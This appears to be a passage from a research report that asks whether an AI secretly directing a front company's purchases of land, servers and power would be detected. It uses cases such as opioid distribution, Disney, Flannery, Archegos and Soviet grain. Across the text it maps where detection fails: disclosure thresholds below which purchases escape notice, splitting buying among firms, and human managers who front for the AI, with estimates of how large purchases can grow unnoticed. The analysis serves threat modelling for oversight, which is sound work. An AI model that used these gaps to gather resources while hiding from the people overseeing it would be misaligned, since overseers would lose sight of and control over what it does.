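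Distributors often raised the limits. In June 2008 Cardinal raised one Williamson pharmacy's hydrocodone limit five times in two weeks, to fifteen times the original figure, and gave no reason in its files. The pharmacy never reached the new limit, but a limit that high could not have caught much. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that were close to their limits so they could ask for an increase before the company had to report "a bunch of orders" to the DEA. Some McKesson staff described increases at their company as "almost automatic".

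Even orders that exceeded the limits seldom led to a report. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 such orders from one pharmacy in Cabell County and reported 16 of them. Some of the others may have been legitimate, but the employees who decided were choosing between a sale and a report that might drive away a customer.

McKesson reported no suspicious orders from West Virginia pharmacies until 1 August 2013, then more than 10,000 over the next four and a half years. The pharmacies' orders probably did not change that much in one summer, but the DEA served McKesson with a warrant and a subpoena in 2013, and McKesson revised its monitoring the same year. The number of reports can therefore depend more on how hard sellers try to find suspicious orders than on how many they receive.

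McKesson also knew very little about some of its largest customers. In 2007 it sold the Sav-Rite pharmacy an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, 36 times the threshold in its own monitoring programme. McKesson's file on the pharmacy held a single document, the owner's declaration that it filled only legitimate prescriptions.

Some pharmacies did give an explanation. Family Discount Pharmacy, in a town of 1,779 people, told Cardinal in June 2008 that it needed a higher limit because one doctor was writing more hydrocodone prescriptions. Cardinal raised the limit, apparently without asking about the doctor. Three months later Cardinal learned that two pharmacists in Kentucky were refusing to fill her prescriptions, but its records do not show that it reconsidered the increase.

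The prescriptions showed why the pharmacy wanted the pills but not whether patients needed them. Similarly, a purchase contract would show why the example company wired $40 million but not who decided to buy the land.

### What the DEA did with the reports

In 2008 the distributor H.D. Smith reported 67 orders from Tug Valley Pharmacy in Williamson within two months. It also told the DEA that two doctors had written about 87 percent of the pharmacy's hydrocodone prescriptions. Both doctors eventually lost or gave up their registrations. But the House Energy and Commerce Committee found no sign that the DEA had investigated the pharmacy itself. The agency did cite sales to Tug Valley in a 2015 case against another distributor.

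The DEA had few people to follow up such reports. In 2006 it had two investigators in West Virginia for diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal use. Most suspicious-order reports went to its regional offices, which handled them in different ways. The central database held reports from only 8 of the roughly 1,400 firms required to report. The DEA could not find the reports sent to the regional offices when the Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General asked for them, according to that office's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019).

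Until about 2010 the DEA used ARCOS mainly to strengthen cases against people it already suspected, much as officials use banks' reports. It blamed its failure to use the data more widely on errors and the slow process of correcting them. This excuse is only partly convincing, because DEA officials could use the data quickly when they had a target in mind. In January 2006 they confronted McKesson with ARCOS figures from the previous October.

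The DEA also became slower to act on what it knew. Its strongest tool is an immediate suspension order, which stops a pharmacy, doctor or distributor from handling controlled drugs while a case proceeds. It issued 58 in fiscal year 2011 and five in 2015. Agency officials said the earlier figure was unusually high because of a campaign against rogue clinics and pharmacies in Florida. The committee also found that DEA lawyers had begun to demand more evidence, and that prosecutors often asked the agency to wait while they built criminal cases. Sav-Rite is one example of such delay. A raid in 2009 closed a second pharmacy with the same owner, who later went to prison, but the Kermit shop kept its registration for more than two years and received at least another million pills.

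### The distributors' defence

Drug distributors argued that they do not create demand and only fill orders from licensed pharmacies for drugs prescribed by licensed doctors, according to a member's statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2018). The member responded that the law still required distributors to know their customers.

The distributors' complaint about vague rules is stronger. The DEA never prescribed a formula for the limits, and it raised no objection when the companies showed it their monitoring programmes. Distributors also heard very little about what happened to their reports. H.D. Smith's former chief executive told Congress "I don't really know" when asked what the DEA did with them. Cardinal asked the agency to name customers that were diverting drugs and promised to stop supplying them. The DEA refused because a pharmacy accused this way would have no hearing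 at which to defend itself.

Each distributor also saw only its own sales. A pharmacy could spread its orders over several suppliers, and one that lost a supplier could look for another. H.D. Smith took Family Discount Pharmacy back as a customer in 2015, shortly after two other distributors had dropped it. Since February 2018 the DEA has let distributors look up how many others supply a customer. Before then, a distributor could have asked the pharmacy for its full dispensing records, which would have shown the total.

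Drug companies facing lawsuits also argued that they had made only as many pills as the DEA permitted, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019). The DEA sets a national production quota for each drug every year, and its 2013 quota for oxycodone was more than four times the 2002 quota. This is a reasonable defence for a manufacturer accused of making too much, but a weak one for a distributor, because a national quota doesn't show how many pills a pharmacy in Kermit needs.

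Judges have disagreed about what the duty requires. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for the three distributors in a case brought by Cabell County and the city of Huntington, finding that they had substantially complied with the law. He read it as requiring them only to guard against pharmacies that were in effect part of the illegal market. In October 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected that reading and set his judgment aside. According to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, distributors must review every order for its size, frequency and pattern. The appeals court accepted that raising a customer's limit broke no explicit DEA rule, but noted that the practice let distributors avoid reporting. It sent the case back to the lower court, so the companies again face a $2.5 billion claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After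 Ruling* (2025).

### Where detection broke down

Recording was the only one of the five stages of detection that worked well in the opioid system. Distributors flagged some orders, reported few of those, and shipped many of the flagged orders they didn't report. The DEA investigated late or not at all. The system failed even though no one had to conceal who was buying. Every pharmacy had a registered name and address, so tracing the buyer was easy, whereas it would be the hardest stage if an AI were directing the purchases.

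It also failed under conditions far better for detection than any that apply to the example company's purchases. The product was dangerous, three firms controlled most of the market, the duty to report was explicit, and the government held the sales records. But doctors across the country had come to believe they should prescribe more opioids, so large orders looked more normal than they should have. A sudden rise in orders for a product nobody expects to be in demand might attract more attention.

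The records proved useful once someone analysed them. In February and March 2018 the DEA searched 80 million transaction reports, along with other data, for unusual patterns. The search produced 366 leads, 188 of which became active investigations. A broader search flagged 7,680 pharmacies, roughly a tenth of all those in America, for potentially excessive purchases between January 2016 and June 2018. The agency could not investigate that many closely. In 2018 Congress ordered the DEA to build a central database of suspicious orders and to share more sales data with distributors. Two years later GAO found that the agency could still do much more with automated analysis, such as comparing orders in one area with those in neighbouring areas.

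### Goods that nobody has to report

No such duty covers most of what the example company buys. Legislators single out goods that can kill people in small quantities, and steel beams and electric motors are harmless in almost anyone's hands. Export controls do not apply to servers that stay in Ohio. Its suppliers do have a few general duties. American sellers may not deal with anyone on a sanctions list and must report cash payments of more than $10,000, but neither rule affects an unlisted company that pays by wire.

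Labour leaves more of a record. The company has to tell the tax authority what it pays most individual contractors, so the government can find out who they are. But these forms identify the worker and the company, not whoever directs the work.

Extending suspicious-order rules to transformers would probably achieve little. Kermit's pill shipments were obviously too large for a town of 406 residents. Suppliers could similarly compare a transformer order with the building it is meant to power. A duty to report mismatches would catch a buyer like the one in the Supermicro case, but not the example company, whose order fits its building.

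### Credit checks and sales staff

Sellers do ask questions about customers when their own money is at risk. A supplier that delivers motors today and expects payment in 30 days is lending the buyer the price of the motors. Before it agrees to these terms, it typically asks for a bank reference and the names of other suppliers, and buys a report from a credit bureau. Dun & Bradstreet, the best-known bureau for American businesses, collects payment records from many suppliers and scores companies from 1 to 100. A score of 80 means a company generally pays on time.

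A bureau of this kind can see purchases from several suppliers at once, which no single seller can do, so it might notice the example company's orders growing a hundredfold. But lenders see a company that grows quickly and pays every bill on time as a good customer. Its score would improve as it grew, and suppliers would become more willing to extend credit.

The check is more likely to cause trouble at the beginning. Suppliers often ask the owner of a small, new company to guarantee its debts personally, so they can pursue that person if it fails. The example company has no known owner who could sign. A cautious credit manager would notice this and might require payment in advance. The bank's ownership form does not show the problem, but the credit manager has no duty to report it and probably no idea that it matters.

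Suppliers question customers more closely about larger commitments. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved special terms for new data centres of more than 25 megawatts served by AEP Ohio, a local power company. The customer has to prove that it is financially sound and pay for at least 85 percent of the power capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. At $100 million, the example company's site is too small to fall under these terms. At $10 billion, it needs hundreds of megawatts, and the power company's staff would want to know who is backing a commitment of up to 12 years. They might still be satisfied with audited accounts and a large deposit.

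Sales staff and visitors can also notice things that are missing from the paperwork. The distributor AmerisourceBergen had reported about 400 suspicious orders from Beckley Pharmacy to the DEA by 2015, when its consultants visited the pharmacy. The pharmacy's security guard told them he had seen numerous drug deals in the car park. AmerisourceBergen stopped supplying the pharmacy but took it back as a customer a year later, after another review.

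A salesperson who visits the example company would see electricians at work and a half-built data centre. After several meetings she might realise that the manager never decides anything himself but waits for a message. Many buyers have to wait for head office, so this alone would hardly alarm her.

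## Large purchases by concealed buyers and when they were noticed

Sellers may become suspicious of a buyer only after it has bought everything it wants. Past cases give a rough idea of how long buyers can hide something important while spending heavily. Disney and a Californian land company hid their names, while the Soviet grain agency and the investment firm Archegos told sellers who they were but hid how much they were buying in total. When Iraq ordered aluminium tubes, American intelligence agencies knew about the order, but most of them were wrong about its purpose.

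### Disney's land in Florida

In April 1964 a lawyer for Walt Disney's company set out to buy land near Orlando for a second theme park. The company wanted 5,000 to 10,000 acres. It bought more than 27,440, at an average of $180 an acre, according to *How Walt Disney World Found Its Home in Florida*, an article by Vagnini for Disney's official fan club. The land cost about $5 million in total, or roughly $50 million in today's money. *When Disney Came to Florida* (2014), published by the state archives' Florida Memory, counts nine front companies among the buyers.

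Disney bought land for its Magic Kingdom through shell companies, hiding its name to keep prices down. In the Los Angeles Times' *How Disney used shell companies to start its Magic Kingdom* (2016), a writer on Disney's parks explains that the price of the remaining land would have soared once landowners heard who had bought the first plot. A lawyer for Global Financial Integrity, a campaign group, objects in the same article that a fair sale requires the seller to know as much as the buyer. She may be right, but companies still buy land this way, so hiding the buyer's name in a land purchase is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

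Local newspapers were the first to notice Disney's land purchases in Florida. The Miami Herald ran the headline "Giant land deal near Orlando revealed" on 27 May 1965, thirteen months after the buying began, according to its article *The secret Florida land deal that became Walt Disney World*. The newspaper knew the approximate acreage and the price, but not the buyer. Rumours named Lockheed, Ford and Howard Hughes. Disney's name also came up several times over a period of months, but nothing distinguished it from the wrong guesses.

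Emily Bavar, an editor at the Orlando Sentinel, identified the buyer after asking Walt Disney directly. He "didn't say yes and he didn't say no", the Orlando Sentinel (1965) reported, but he knew a surprising amount about Florida's climate and tourists, which suggested he had plans there. The paper named his company on 24 October 1965, eighteen months after the buying began, when Disney had completed most of its purchases. Banks and regulators seem to have played no part in the discovery, and Congress did not pass the Bank Secrecy Act until 1970.

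Bavar could ask her question because Disney was an obvious candidate. So few companies had a use for 27,000 acres of swamp that a reporter could consider them one by one. A reporter trying to find out who was behind the example company would list technology firms, investors and foreign governments, but not the AI directing it.

### Flannery Associates

Flannery Associates began buying farmland in Solano County, between San Francisco and Sacramento, in 2018. It spent $800 million on 140 farms over five years, according to The Real Deal's *Feds Probe Flannery's Farmland Buys Near Air Force Base* (2023). *California needs to step up after shadowy land deals* (Cabaldon, 2023) put the total closer to $1 billion for 52,000 acres, which made Flannery the county's largest landowner. Other counts go up to 55,000 acres.

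People in the county knew about Flannery's land purchases. The deeds were public, and the land lay around Travis Air Force Base, a major military airfield in the western United States. According to ABC7 News, people had raised concerns about the purchases since 2018. But Flannery had registered in Delaware, where a company need not disclose its owners, and local, state and federal officials could not find out who owned it.

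The Air Force investigated, but after eight months the government could not identify the people behind Flannery or rule out a threat to national security, Sierra (2023) reported that July in *'Mystery company' buys $800M worth of land near Travis AFB*. By August, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, was also looking into the purchases, according to a CNN report cited by the military news site Task & Purpose (2023).

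That month, Flannery polled residents about a plan for a new city, and the mayor of Fairfield, the county seat, learned of the plan from the poll. On 25 August The New York Times identified the investors, who included wealthy figures from Silicon Valley. NewsNation's *Who is behind Flannery Associates, the mystery California land buyers?* lists the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Michael Moritz and the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. Flannery's lawyers had said all along that Americans controlled the company and had supplied 97 percent of its capital. This seems to have been true, but officials could not check it.

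Flannery's purchases went through the first four of the five stages of detection, but not the last. The county recorded them, neighbours and politicians flagged and reported them, and the Air Force investigated. Its investigators had a company name and a map, but after eight months they still could not name the owners. They were looking mainly for a foreign government. After the investors came forward, John Garamendi, the local congressman, told KQED, a public broadcaster, "We were concerned it might be the Chinese. Well, we're still concerned."

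An official in the same position today would have little more information. The federal ownership register no longer covers American companies. Flannery's bank must have had at least one name on record, but the Air Force could not request it without a legal basis.

Flannery told another congressman that it needed secrecy to make its purchases, but it still paid what Garamendi told KQED was an unusually high price for dry grazing land. It spent $800 million on 54,000 acres, an average of almost $15,000 an acre. Flannery came into the open because it needed the consent of the county's voters to build a city on farmland, which would have been hard to seek anonymously.

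### Soviet grain and Archegos's shares

In the summer of 1972 the Soviet Union's grain-trading agency, Exportkhleb, bought over 400 million bushels of American wheat for about $700 million, or $5 billion to $6 billion in today's money. Luttrell (1973) calculated in *The Russian Wheat Deal Hindsight vs. Foresight*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, that this was 30 percent of an average American wheat crop.

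The agency's buyers had arrived in Washington at the end of June and telephoned the big grain traders from a hotel. Each trader knew who the customer was, but none seems to have known how much the others were selling. GAO's *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia* lists six sellers, whose sales ranged from 20 million to 197 million bushels. The day before the first of these sales, the five companies that opened their books had together committed to sell slightly more wheat than they owned. A trader who expected a purchase on this scale would have stocked up first.

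Wheat prices provided little early evidence of the purchases. At American ports, the price rose by about 7 percent between 3 July and 1 August, then by another 14 percent in six days, by which time the Soviet agency had done much of its buying. An export subsidy had also shielded the agency from the increase, because the US government paid exporters the difference between the domestic price and a target of about $1.63 a bushel. The subsidy cost $316 million that year instead of the planned $67 million.

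The public learned the scale of the purchases in August from a trade publication, which had received telephone calls from a man who called himself John Smith and whose identity remained unknown. John Fialka of the Washington Star reported this and also found that the Department of Agriculture had suppressed two reports on Soviet crop failures. Senior officials insisted that they had learned the size of the purchases only after the deals were complete.

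Another office in the same department held figures that might have warned the officials in charge of the subsidy. Large traders had to report their grain holdings and commitments to the Commodity Exchange Authority, which regulated the futures markets. GAO concluded that these reports would have alerted the officials sooner if they had been properly collected and compared. The assistant secretary responsible learned about a year too late that the data existed. GAO was probably a little optimistic, because the reports on physical grain came in weekly and did not separate exports from domestic sales. A jump in one trader's commitments could therefore have meant several things, though six jumps at once would have been harder to dismiss.

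Congress responded in 1973 by making exporters report their sales. According to a Department of Agriculture fact sheet, an exporter that sells 100,000 tonnes of wheat or more to one country in a day must now report the sale by the next afternoon. The Soviet purchases totaled about 11.7 million tonnes, about 117 times that threshold. Even the smallest of the six sellers sold about 550,000 tonnes.

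Large purchases still came as a surprise after export reporting began. GAO's *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues* (1978) found that the new system "was not effective as an early warning system", partly because it did not cover purchases that a buyer was still planning. Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting* describes a later episode, after a 1975 agreement that relied on the Soviet Union to tell the United States if its yearly purchases exceeded 8 million tons.

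Archegos Capital Management concealed its total for longer and on a far larger scale. It was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money, and it belonged to the investor Bill Hwang. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), filed by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, Archegos's positions grew as follows:

| Date | Archegos's own capital | Total positions |
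|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | $1.6 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 1 January 2021 | $7.7 billion | $54 billion |
| 22 March 2021 | over $36 billion | over $160 billion |

An investor who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's shares must disclose it publicly. By March 2021 Archegos had exposure to over half the shares of the broadcaster ViacomCBS and over 70 percent of the shares of GSX Techedu, a Chinese education company, based on its own estimate of the shares available. It disclosed neither position. Most of the exposure came from swaps, which did not count towards the 5 percent. Under these contracts, a bank pays the investor when a share price rises and collects from the investor when it falls. Americans for Financial Reform (2021), a campaign group, also blamed an exemption for family offices, which meant that Archegos never reported its positions to the SEC.

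About a dozen banks and brokers dealt with Archegos. Each could see only the positions it had financed and had to trust the firm about the rest. Some asked questions, and the SEC alleged that Archegos's staff lied in reply. The buying also moved share prices. When an analyst asked Hwang whether a rise in ViacomCBS was a sign of strength, he answered, "No. It is a sign of me buying." Outsiders could see the rise but did not know the reason for it.

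Archegos collapsed in under a week in late March 2021, when falling prices led the banks to demand more collateral than it had. SEC (2022) announced charges thirteen months later, and a jury convicted Hwang in 2024. The banks had known his name, his address and that his previous firm had pleaded guilty in 2012 to insider trading. Their customer checks identified him but did not cover how much he was buying.

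The example company's purchases would be easier to add up than those of either of these buyers, as long as it paid for everything from one account, because its bank would see the total. If it split its purchases among a hundred companies, its case would be more like that of Archegos, and someone would have to combine the records. Dealers have had to report swaps to central databases since November 2021, so this is now possible for them, but no such database exists for transformers or building land.

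### A purchase that analysts misread

Monitoring succeeded in early 2001, when American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. Such tubes were on international control lists because they could have nuclear uses, and United Nations resolutions barred Iraq from importing them. In June, authorities abroad seized a first shipment of about 2,000. Analysts then had the buyer's name, the quantity and samples.

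The Central Intelligence Agency judged in April that the tubes Iraq had ordered were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. A day later the Department of Energy, which had the government's main enrichment experts, judged that another use was more likely. By May it had found one in artillery rockets, for which Iraq had bought similar tubes before. Iraq had 160,000 such tubes in 1989. In October 2002 most agencies nevertheless cited the order as compelling evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors in Iraq concluded that rockets best explained the order, and found no sign of a renewed nuclear programme.

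Each side of the argument found support in how Iraq made the purchase. The CIA counted the secrecy of the order as a sign of a nuclear purpose. The Department of Energy noted that Iraq had used several agents, collected quotes from many suppliers and haggled over the price, which suggested ordinary military purchasing. Past failure also influenced the analysts, who had discovered in 1991 that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought and did not want to underestimate it again.

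An investigator who suspected that an AI was directing purchases would face a harder version of this problem. Experts can test the physical properties of aluminium tubes against their stated use, but servers and transformers in a working data centre fit their stated use whoever gives the orders. The investigator would therefore have to rely on weaker evidence, such as secrecy and odd purchasing habits. A few publicised failures to spot an AI buyer might also lead officials to suspect one behind every reclusive developer.

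### The five cases compared

| Buyer | Amount | What stayed hidden, and for how long | Who noticed first | Part played by formal monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney, 1964–65 | 27,440 acres, about $5 million | The name, for 18 months | Local newspapers | None known |
| Soviet Union, 1972 | Over 400 million bushels, about $700 million | The total, for one to two months | A trade publication | Reports existed, but the responsible officials did not use them |
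| Iraq, about 2001 | 60,000 tubes ordered | The purpose, in dispute for over two years | Intelligence agencies | Controls gave grounds to seize a shipment |
| Flannery, 2018–23 | About 54,000 acres, at least $800 million | The investors, for five years | Local residents and officials | Federal investigators could not name them |
| Archegos, 2020–21 | Over $160 billion in positions | The total, for about a year | Its banks, when it could not pay | The 5 percent rule did not cover most of its positions |

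How long these buyers stayed hidden depended less on how much they bought than on what they did next. Adjusted for inflation, Flannery spent less in five years than the Soviet agency spent in two months. Both amounts were far smaller than the positions Archegos built up in one year. The Soviet Union had to load its wheat onto ships, and Archegos had borrowed so much that a fall in prices was enough to ruin it. Flannery could leave its land unused until it wanted to build.

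No bank's report or company register revealed what was hidden in any of the five cases. Newspapers named Disney and Flannery before any public authority did, and a trade publication broke the news of the Soviet purchases. These cases don't prove that bank reports and company registers are useless, since a confidential report may have helped without anyone mentioning it, and the Disney and Soviet purchases predate most modern checks.

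### Secrecy in the data-centre business

Many buyers of land for data centres now hide their names. In 2025 NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposals for American data centres in 14 states and found that local officials had signed confidentiality agreements in most of them. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, studied 31 Virginia localities that had data centres or plans for them and found such agreements in 25. The applicant is often a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, and the project may have a code name.

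The developers' reasons are much like Disney's. They want to keep land prices down and competitors uninformed, and some want to avoid opposition until their plans are further along.

In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted to sell 290 acres for a development called Project Blue. The county had signed a confidentiality agreement, and the public did not know who would use the site. In July the news site Arizona Luminaria named Amazon's cloud division, after finding it in a county document from 2023. In August the Tucson city council voted unanimously against annexing the site. The developer needed the annexation for its water supply.

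LoPucki's claim that a company without a visible owner attracts no suspicion now seems true of data-centre developers, at least when they buy land. This makes an AI buyer harder to detect. Large purchases are otherwise easier to monitor because there are few large buyers to compare, but a monitor that treated a concealed name as a warning sign would raise false alarms within that small group.

The secrecy is only partial, though. Some Pima County officials had known of Amazon's involvement for about two years, and reporters could find it in the files. Under a typical confidentiality agreement, a few people in local government learn the buyer's name and promise not to repeat it. If they asked the example company who its parent was, the manager would have no name to give. A company that says it has no parent is unusual in this business and might interest a careful official, but an independent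 start-up would say the same thing.

Local opposition helped to block or delay $98 billion worth of American data centre projects in the second quarter of 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict construction in various ways, according to a CNBC count given in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

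Opponents read planning files, request public records and attend hearings, unpaid and with more persistence than a bank analyst can give to one customer. If the example company wanted to build on a site that needed rezoning, its manager might have to answer questions in front of several hundred angry neighbours. However, Capital B reports that opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution. They would ask how loud the cooling fans are and who pays for the new power line, and the manager could answer both questions. If he lost the vote, the company would build elsewhere, and nobody would have learned who directs it.

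Whether any of this happens depends on the size of the site. The chips that the example company could buy for $100 million would draw 6.5 megawatts at most. A data centre that small could fit into an existing industrial building. The projects that attract crowds of protesters are often fifty times larger.

### Purchases large enough to force disclosure

American law requires disclosure of some purchases above a certain size, whether or not anyone finds them suspicious. The table applies the main thresholds in force in December 2026 to the example company's three levels of yearly spending. Each row shows the result if the company spends the whole sum on that kind of purchase.

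| Purchase | Threshold | Who must learn of it | $1 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a listed company | More than 5% | The public | Only if the company is worth under $20 million | If it is worth under $2 billion | If it is worth under $200 billion |
| Taking over a company | $133.9 million, with exemptions | Federal competition authorities | No | No | Yes |
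| Farmland, foreign buyer | Generally more than 10 acres | Department of Agriculture | No, as the buyer is American | No | No |
| Wheat for export | 100,000 tonnes in a day to one country | Department of Agriculture | No | Yes, if bought at once | Yes |
| Electricity, AEP Ohio | New data centres over 25 megawatts | The power company | No | No | Yes |
| Electricity, Texas | 75 megawatts | The power company | No | No | Yes |

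If the company spent $1 million, it would reach almost none of the thresholds in the table. At $100 million, its purchases of servers, transformers, land and labour would not reach any of them. It would reach one only by buying something it had no use for, such as a large stake in a smallish listed company or a 100,000-tonne shipload of wheat ($22 million at an assumed $220 a tonne). At $10 billion it could hardly avoid disclosure, because it would need hundreds of megawatts of power.

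Most of the disclosures would not identify an AI principal either. In a merger filing, the buyer must name its ultimate parent, defined as an entity that no other entity controls, so the example company would name itself. In Texas, a 2025 law requires large customers to tell the power company whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state, so that it can avoid planning for the same data centre twice. That would reveal that a buyer was considering several sites, but not who was instructing the buyer.

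The 5 percent rule comes closest to the test needed here, because it depends on who makes the decisions. It applies to anyone who has the power to vote the shares or decide when to sell them, even if the shares are in another name. But it relies on the decision-maker being a person or an organisation that can sign a form, and it would not apply to a company that buys servers.

The foreign farmland rule would not have helped with Flannery, whose owners were nearly all American. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States also reviews purchases by foreign buyers near certain military bases, but its reviews establish whether a buyer is foreign, so a purely American buyer acting for an unknown principal is largely outside their scope.

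### How large a purchase can grow before someone asks

These cases and thresholds support only rough ranges. The table gives estimates of how large a purchase would probably have to be before people outside the transaction (reporters, officials or a large supplier's managers) started asking who was behind it.

| Purchase | Estimated range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land in one county | $20 million to $200 million | Disney, Flannery |
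| Chips and servers | $500 million to $5 billion | Cases of chip smuggling |
| Traded goods, such as grain or transformers | 5 to 30 percent of a year's supply | Soviet grain |
| Shares, bought directly | 5 percent of a company | The disclosure rule |
| Shares, through swaps | $10 billion to over $100 billion in positions | Archegos |
| Labour | Several hundred to 10,000 people | Calculation only |

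Land has the lowest range because neighbours notice purchases and deeds are public. Acreage probably matters more than price. Disney's purchase of 27,000 acres drew press attention at about $50 million in today's money, while a single $40 million plot for a data centre might seem routine if the zoning already allowed one.

For chips, the smuggling cases suggest that officials don't act until purchases reach billions of dollars. The example company's purchases are lawful, so the top of the range is the better guide. For traded goods, others notice a large buyer when they can't get what they need. By spending $10 billion, the company could buy about 11 percent of a year's supply of Nvidia's newest chips, which is within the range, and it might well buy a similar share of some kinds of transformer.

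The estimate for labour is by far the weakest, because it rests on the chance that any one person exposes the company, which nobody has measured. Flannery's history gives a rough indication. If it bought its 140 farms from 140 separate sellers at a steady pace, then on average 70 sellers had already dealt with it at any given time during the five years. If each had a 1 in 100 chance per year of exposing the investors, the secret would have had only a 3 percent chance of lasting (0.99^350). At 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been 70 percent, which fits what happened much better. But this may understate the risk from employees, because an accountant who works for a buyer knows far more than a seller who meets him twice, and because Flannery is famous for having kept its secret.

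That last problem affects all these estimates, since a history can include only buyers whose secrets came out. In the five cases, the hidden fact typically came out after about 18 months. If for each of them there were another buyer of similar size whose secret never came out, half of all such buyers would have stayed hidden longer than Flannery, and the typical time would be at least five years. The correction is probably smaller for land, because a buyer who wants to build must eventually apply for permission, but it could be large for shares and computing power.

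A second bias partly offsets the first. The record also lacks buyers who were exposed early, such as a developer whose name leaked after he bought his second plot, because nobody writes histories of them. If there are many such cases, the lower ends of the ranges should come down.

An AI buyer would differ from these human buyers in ways that could make it harder or easier to detect. It has no fellow conspirators to betray it, but this may matter less than expected because the human conspirators kept quiet for a long time. Seven people at Disney knew of the project at the start, and the secret came out when Walt Disney gave an unconvincing answer. Flannery's investors said nothing for five years. Two of Archegos's executives pleaded guilty and testified against Hwang, but only after the firm had collapsed.

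Because the AI needs human staff, its purchases should be noticed sooner, but people seem quite willing to work for someone they can't identify. Disney's lawyer told a Miami law firm only that he represented a large public company, and the firm helped him buy land. The example company's contractors have even less reason to be curious, since they know their employer's name and he pays them on time. The best witnesses are the few people who take instructions directly, and there might be no more than five or ten of them even at $100 million a year.

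Two other differences favour the AI more clearly. Disney and Flannery had to reveal themselves to get what they wanted, but the example company can open its data centre under its own name and never has to announce anything else. Reporters and officials also stopped looking once they found a rich man or a famous company, because that answered their question. In the example company's case, they would find a manager of modest means and a profitable software business. Some would stop there, but others would ask how such a man came to be spending $10 billion a year. At $100 million a year, that question may not yet seem worth asking.
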